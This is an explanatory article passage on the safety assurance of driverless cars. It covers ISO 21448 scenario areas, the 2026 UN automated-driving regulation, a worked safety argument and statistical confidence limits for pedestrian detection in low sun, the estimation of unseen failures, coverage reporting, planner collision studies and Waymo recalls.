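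Tests that find nothing wrong are also useful. If the developers test how the car handles people with umbrellas and find that it handles them as well as other people, that scenario moves from area 4 to area 1. Scenarios can also move from area 1 to area 3 if retraining creates a weakness that nobody notices.

Hodge and colleagues connect the areas to clauses of the standard. Failure groups are relevant to clause 7, which covers the search for triggering conditions. Clause 10 requires developers to verify that the car handles the known scenarios, and clause 11 requires them to validate it against unknown ones. Clause 11 is harder because developers cannot write a test for a condition they have not thought of, so they can only sample widely and estimate what they have missed.

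The area a scenario belongs to also depends on how precisely the scenario is described. "Pedestrians in low sun" may be in area 1 after the repair while "pedestrians in low sun on a wet road" is still in area 3, because reflections from the road could hide people's legs.

### The new UN rules

The four standards are not laws, although laws and contracts can refer to them. Binding international rules for driverless cars are new. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system for the driving system's whole life. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) reports that they must also provide structured evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. They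 must monitor its performance on the road, report the results, and equip each vehicle to store safety-relevant data. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

Failure analysis could help with several of these duties. Failure groups can support the evidence on risk, and developers can compare new failures from the fleet with the known groups. If the hypothetical developers use generated images as evidence, the credibility rule will probably require them to show that the detector responds to a simulated low sun as it does to a real one.

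The forum adopted the same rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition. China is drafting mandatory national standards based on the regulation, with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). Systems at both levels do all the driving under certain conditions, and Level 4 systems do not rely on a human to take over.

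Reports differ on when the rules take effect. An official of the responsible UN working party told AFP he expected January 2027, while WAM reported "roughly one month" after adoption. The two dates may refer to the two agreements, but neither report says so. The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems, such as a pedestrian detector that only supports a human driver.

### An argument for pedestrians in low sun

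Suppose the invented detector is part of a driverless car that also has a radar. The developers want to claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk to pedestrians in low sun. To test this claim, they first have to decide what "unreasonable" means.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO 21448 allows several principles for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. One is that the new system must be at least as good as what it replaces. Another, positive risk balance, requires the benefits to outweigh any new risks. A third requires developers to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The choice matters because a car that is safer than human drivers overall could have a positive risk balance and still be less safe than they are when the sun is low.

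Developers then turn the general criterion into a target for each kind of scenario. Assume that the car may fail to brake in time for at most one in 1,000 pedestrians who step in front of it in low sun. If it meets such a pedestrian once every 100,000 kilometres, this allows one failure in 100 million kilometres. The claim could then rest on five narrower ones:

| Claim | Evidence | An assessor's objection |
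|---|---|---|
| Low sun makes the old detector miss people | It missed about 100 of 500 people in low sun in the held-out half, and far fewer of the people matched to them | The real cause could be something nobody recorded, such as dark clothing |
| Retraining largely repaired this | On new recordings of 1,000 people in low sun, the old detector missed 200 and the new one 60 | All the recordings are from spring, and the winter sun stays low for longer |
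| Retraining caused no new weakness | The developers grouped the new misses and repeated all earlier tests | A new weakness may be too rare to form a group |
| The radar finds most of the people whom the camera still misses | It missed only 12 of those 60 | The radar may detect a person but classify them as a post |
| The whole car brakes in time | It did so in all of 3,000 test encounters | The encounters may resemble each other more than they resemble the road |

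The failure group and the attribution maps support only the first claim. They explain why the developers tested low sun and chose these images for retraining. The evidence on how often the detector fails comes from counting misses in data not used in the search. An assessor could reject the developers' explanation of the cause and still accept that misses fell from 200 to 60.

The fourth claim is easy to overstate. Suppose the radar misses 5% of all pedestrians. If its misses were independent of the camera's, the two sensors would both miss 6% × 5%, or 0.3%, of pedestrians in low sun. The measured figure is 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%, which is four times as high. Both sensors might miss people who stand close to parked cars. An assessor should therefore require the measured joint miss rate rather than the product of the two separate rates.

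If the developers added the runtime monitor to the argument, the assessor would ask whether the car can respond usefully to an alarm. Shinde and colleagues distinguish the fallback a car is designed to perform from what it can achieve in a particular scene, and they list sun glare and blocked hard shoulders among the reasons the two can differ.

Even if all five claims are true, the main claim could still be false. For example, the car might brake correctly but be hit from behind and pushed into the pedestrian. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) mentions Assurance 2.0, an approach that makes such "defeaters" an explicit part of the safety case. This seems better than leaving the assessor to find them.

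### What 3,000 encounters without a failure establish

If the car fails in a share p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the probability of no failure in 3,000 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the upper limit with 95% confidence, the developers look for the p at which so good a result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The car therefore fails in at most about 0.1% of encounters, with 95% confidence, which just meets the target. When there are no failures, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of encounters, so a target of one in a million would take three million encounters without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%, and the developers would need about 4,740 encounters in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 0.1%.

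The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The encounters are independent. If the developers staged 300 different encounters and repeated each ten times with the same result, they have 300 independent tests and the limit is 1%.
- The encounters are a fair sample of those on the road. If every test used an adult dummy on a dry street, the limit says nothing about children or rain.
- The software stays the same. After retraining, the count strictly starts again.
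- The developers would have recognised every failure.

Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when the first assumption is in doubt, so that the assessor is unsure whether the outcome of one decision depends on the outcome of the last. The lowest confidence that the assessor could justify rises at first as the run without failures gets longer, but it eventually falls towards zero. This is because a very long run of successes is also what one would expect if favourable conditions tend to persist, and more kilometres on the same sunny motorway may add almost nothing to the evidence of how the software handles difficult conditions.

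### Why failure records need detail

Salako and Muhammad mainly study the fidelity of operational data, meaning how much detail the records contain, such as whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm. They do not measure how closely test conditions match the road.

Their example is a monitor that either accepts the car's planned action or intervenes. Before seeing any driving data, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets its development target. Many different sets of beliefs fit that statement, so the method uses whichever gives the lowest confidence after the data arrive:

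confidence = 0.9 · L₁ / (0.9 · L₁ + 0.1 · L₂)

L₁ is the lowest probability that a sufficiently reliable monitor would produce the observed record, and L₂ is the highest probability that an unreliable one would. L₁ has to be about 2.1 times L₂ for 95% confidence.

Distinguishing misses from false alarms in the records can affect the assessor's confidence only after the monitor has failed. If the records show one failure but not its type, further driving without failures restores the confidence. But suppose they show that the failure was a miss, and the assessor can't rule out that a reliable monitor's rare failures would all be false alarms. Such a monitor could not produce a miss, so L₁ is zero, and the confidence drops to zero and stays there however much further driving follows.

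If the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of failure, recovery is possible but slow. In one case, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. It then needed about 10 trillion more to recover, roughly a thousand times as many as it needed when the record did not show the type of failure.

These are worst cases with invented targets, and a less sceptical assessor would not lose all confidence after one miss. The study doesn't convert its figures into accidents per kilometre. In practice, an assessor who ignores missing details, believing this is cautious, may be too optimistic. If the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between misses and false alarms and using the lowest. For the invented car, it would be simpler to record each failure's type, along with the conditions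 and the software version.

Some details are hard to establish even with complete recordings. If a monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the model they use.

### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

The limit of 0.1% concerns how often the car fails, but clause 11 of ISO 21448 also raises the question of how many kinds of failure the developers have yet to find. The Good–Turing estimate gives a partial answer:

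share of further failures that will be of unseen kinds ≈ N₁ / N

The probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is estimated as N₁/N, where N is the number of failures so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If 9 of the 300 misses in the discovery half resemble no other miss, the estimate is 9/300, or 3%. This works because, if one of the 300 misses were removed at random and treated as the next failure, there would be a 9 in 300 chance that none of the remaining misses was of the same kind.

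The estimate is based on only nine such misses, so its sampling error is about two percentage points either way, possibly more. It also assumes that future failures come from the same roads, weather and software as the first 300. A car that has never driven in snow may have a dozen unseen kinds of failure there that the estimate would not include.

The harder assumption is that the developers can tell which misses are of the same kind. Clustering doesn't settle this, and DBSCAN may have discarded the nine unusual misses as noise. If the developers ignored the noise, N₁ would be zero and they would conclude that they had seen every kind of miss. If DBSCAN labelled 45 misses as noise and they counted each as a separate kind, the estimate would be 15%. Someone has to decide which of these misses belong together, and two people may decide differently. Counting repeated frames of the same person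 separately would make the estimate too low.

The 3% is also easy to misread because it is a share of failures. The nine unusual misses behind it are only about 0.2% of the 4,980 pedestrians in the discovery half. If retraining removed 240 of the 300 misses but none of these nine, the estimate would rise from 3% to 15%, even though the detector had become much better and the risk from unseen kinds of failure had not changed. The estimate also does not measure how dangerous the unseen kinds are.

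### Reporting coverage for each condition

An assessor also needs to know how much evidence stands behind each result. Hüger, whose comparison of ways to choose 200 frames for inspection appeared earlier, developed it as part of a protocol called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage (RISC). A slice is a set of frames that share a condition. The protocol starts with a language model, which suggests dangerous conditions for engineers to review. Engineers then write a simple rule to recognise each condition, such as low average brightness for night. Each condition gets a weight based on four factors:

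weight ∝ severity × exposure × (1 / detectability) × overreliance

Overreliance is the risk that good average performance leads people to trust the system too much. Each frame's score is the sum of the weights of its conditions, and engineers inspect the frames with the highest scores. They then report each result along with how well the frames cover the relevant condition.

The table converts Hüger's published percentages into numbers of frames. "Simple rules" is a selection based on obvious difficulties, without the weights.

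| Condition | Weight | All 1,000 frames | Random 200 | Simple rules, 200 | Highest scores, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near a vehicle | 0.23 | 122 | 30 | 24 | 122 |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 249 | 47 | 46 | 166 |
| Glare or backlight | 0.11 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 26 | 4 | 7 | 25 |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 100 | 19 | 23 | 21 |

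The risk score selected every frame with a pedestrian near a vehicle but none of the three with glare, the condition closest to low sun. A frame with glare and no other difficulty scores 0.11, less than a frame with a single small pedestrian. Hüger gave glare a low weight partly because it was rare in the 1,000 frames. This seems wrong for a safety case, because developers know least about conditions that are rare in the data. Hüger suggests combining the ranking with quotas for each condition in future, which would largely solve this problem.

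The rules for crowds, small pedestrians and pedestrians near vehicles also rely on the detector's own boxes. If the detector misses everyone in a frame, none of these rules applies, and the frame may get a score of zero. Hüger acknowledges that the tags and the tested detector may share weaknesses.

The last step of the protocol is the most useful for the invented detector, and it doesn't require access to the network's weights. The developers could report that the old detector missed 20% of 1,000 people in low sun, and that only ten of the 1,000 were also half hidden by a parked car and pushing a pram. They would report the result for those ten but state that it doesn't support any claim about the combination.

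### When the network is right and the car still crashes

Evidence on the detector would be of limited use if most crashes had other causes. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz examined what caused crashes with DiffusionDrive, a network that plans a car's path directly from camera images. They used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that stages dangerous encounters with another vehicle, and counted that vehicle as detected if DiffusionDrive found it in at least half of the cases in which it was 5 to 35 metres away.

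| Other vehicle | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Not detected, collision | Not detected, no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| From the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions (27.8 out of 29.0). This figure fell from 97.8% to 89.3% when Seyam and colleagues raised the share of detections required by the definition from 30% to 70%. For a second planner, SparseDrive, the figure was 95.8% at the original setting.

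Further evidence comes from retraining. Seyam and colleagues left the perception part of each network unchanged and trained only the planning part on 50 generated scenes, mixed with ordinary driving data. Each scene showed a dangerous manoeuvre by another vehicle and a safe way to avoid it. The collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive and from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive. (The 37.5% is higher than the 29.0% in the table because the simulator's official rate gives each type of encounter equal weight.)

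Perception still matters. When DiffusionDrive failed to detect an oncoming vehicle, 79% of encounters ended in a collision, compared with 56% when it detected the vehicle. Misses were rare because the scenes contained one nearby vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists. A person in front of a low sun is much harder to detect than a car, so in scenes with pedestrians, the share of collisions that follow a miss would probably be higher. The study covers only two planners in one simulator, but it shows that a good detector is not enough to support the fifth claim in the low-sun argument, that the whole car brakes in time.

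A recall of Waymo's robotaxis shows the same gap on a real road. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept it away, but nobody was injured (The Washington Times, 2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

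In a test of the perception software alone, this encounter would probably count as a success, so it would not appear in a list of failures, and no grouping of embeddings would reveal it. The developers would have to record what the car did after each correct detection and look for patterns in those records too.

Even an official report sometimes leaves the cause of a failure undetermined. In July 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars could drive at speed into construction zones on motorways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving the wrong priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". More training images of construction zones would help only with the recognition failure.

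On the day of the flood incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. In May, it was still developing a final remedy. Restricting where and when cars drive removes a hazardous scenario from the operational design domain without improving the software, and it works only if the company can predict where the hazard will occur. Low sun is easier to predict than a flood because the sun's position depends only on the place, date and time. But to avoid low sun completely, the invented car would have to stay off many westbound streets on every clear evening.
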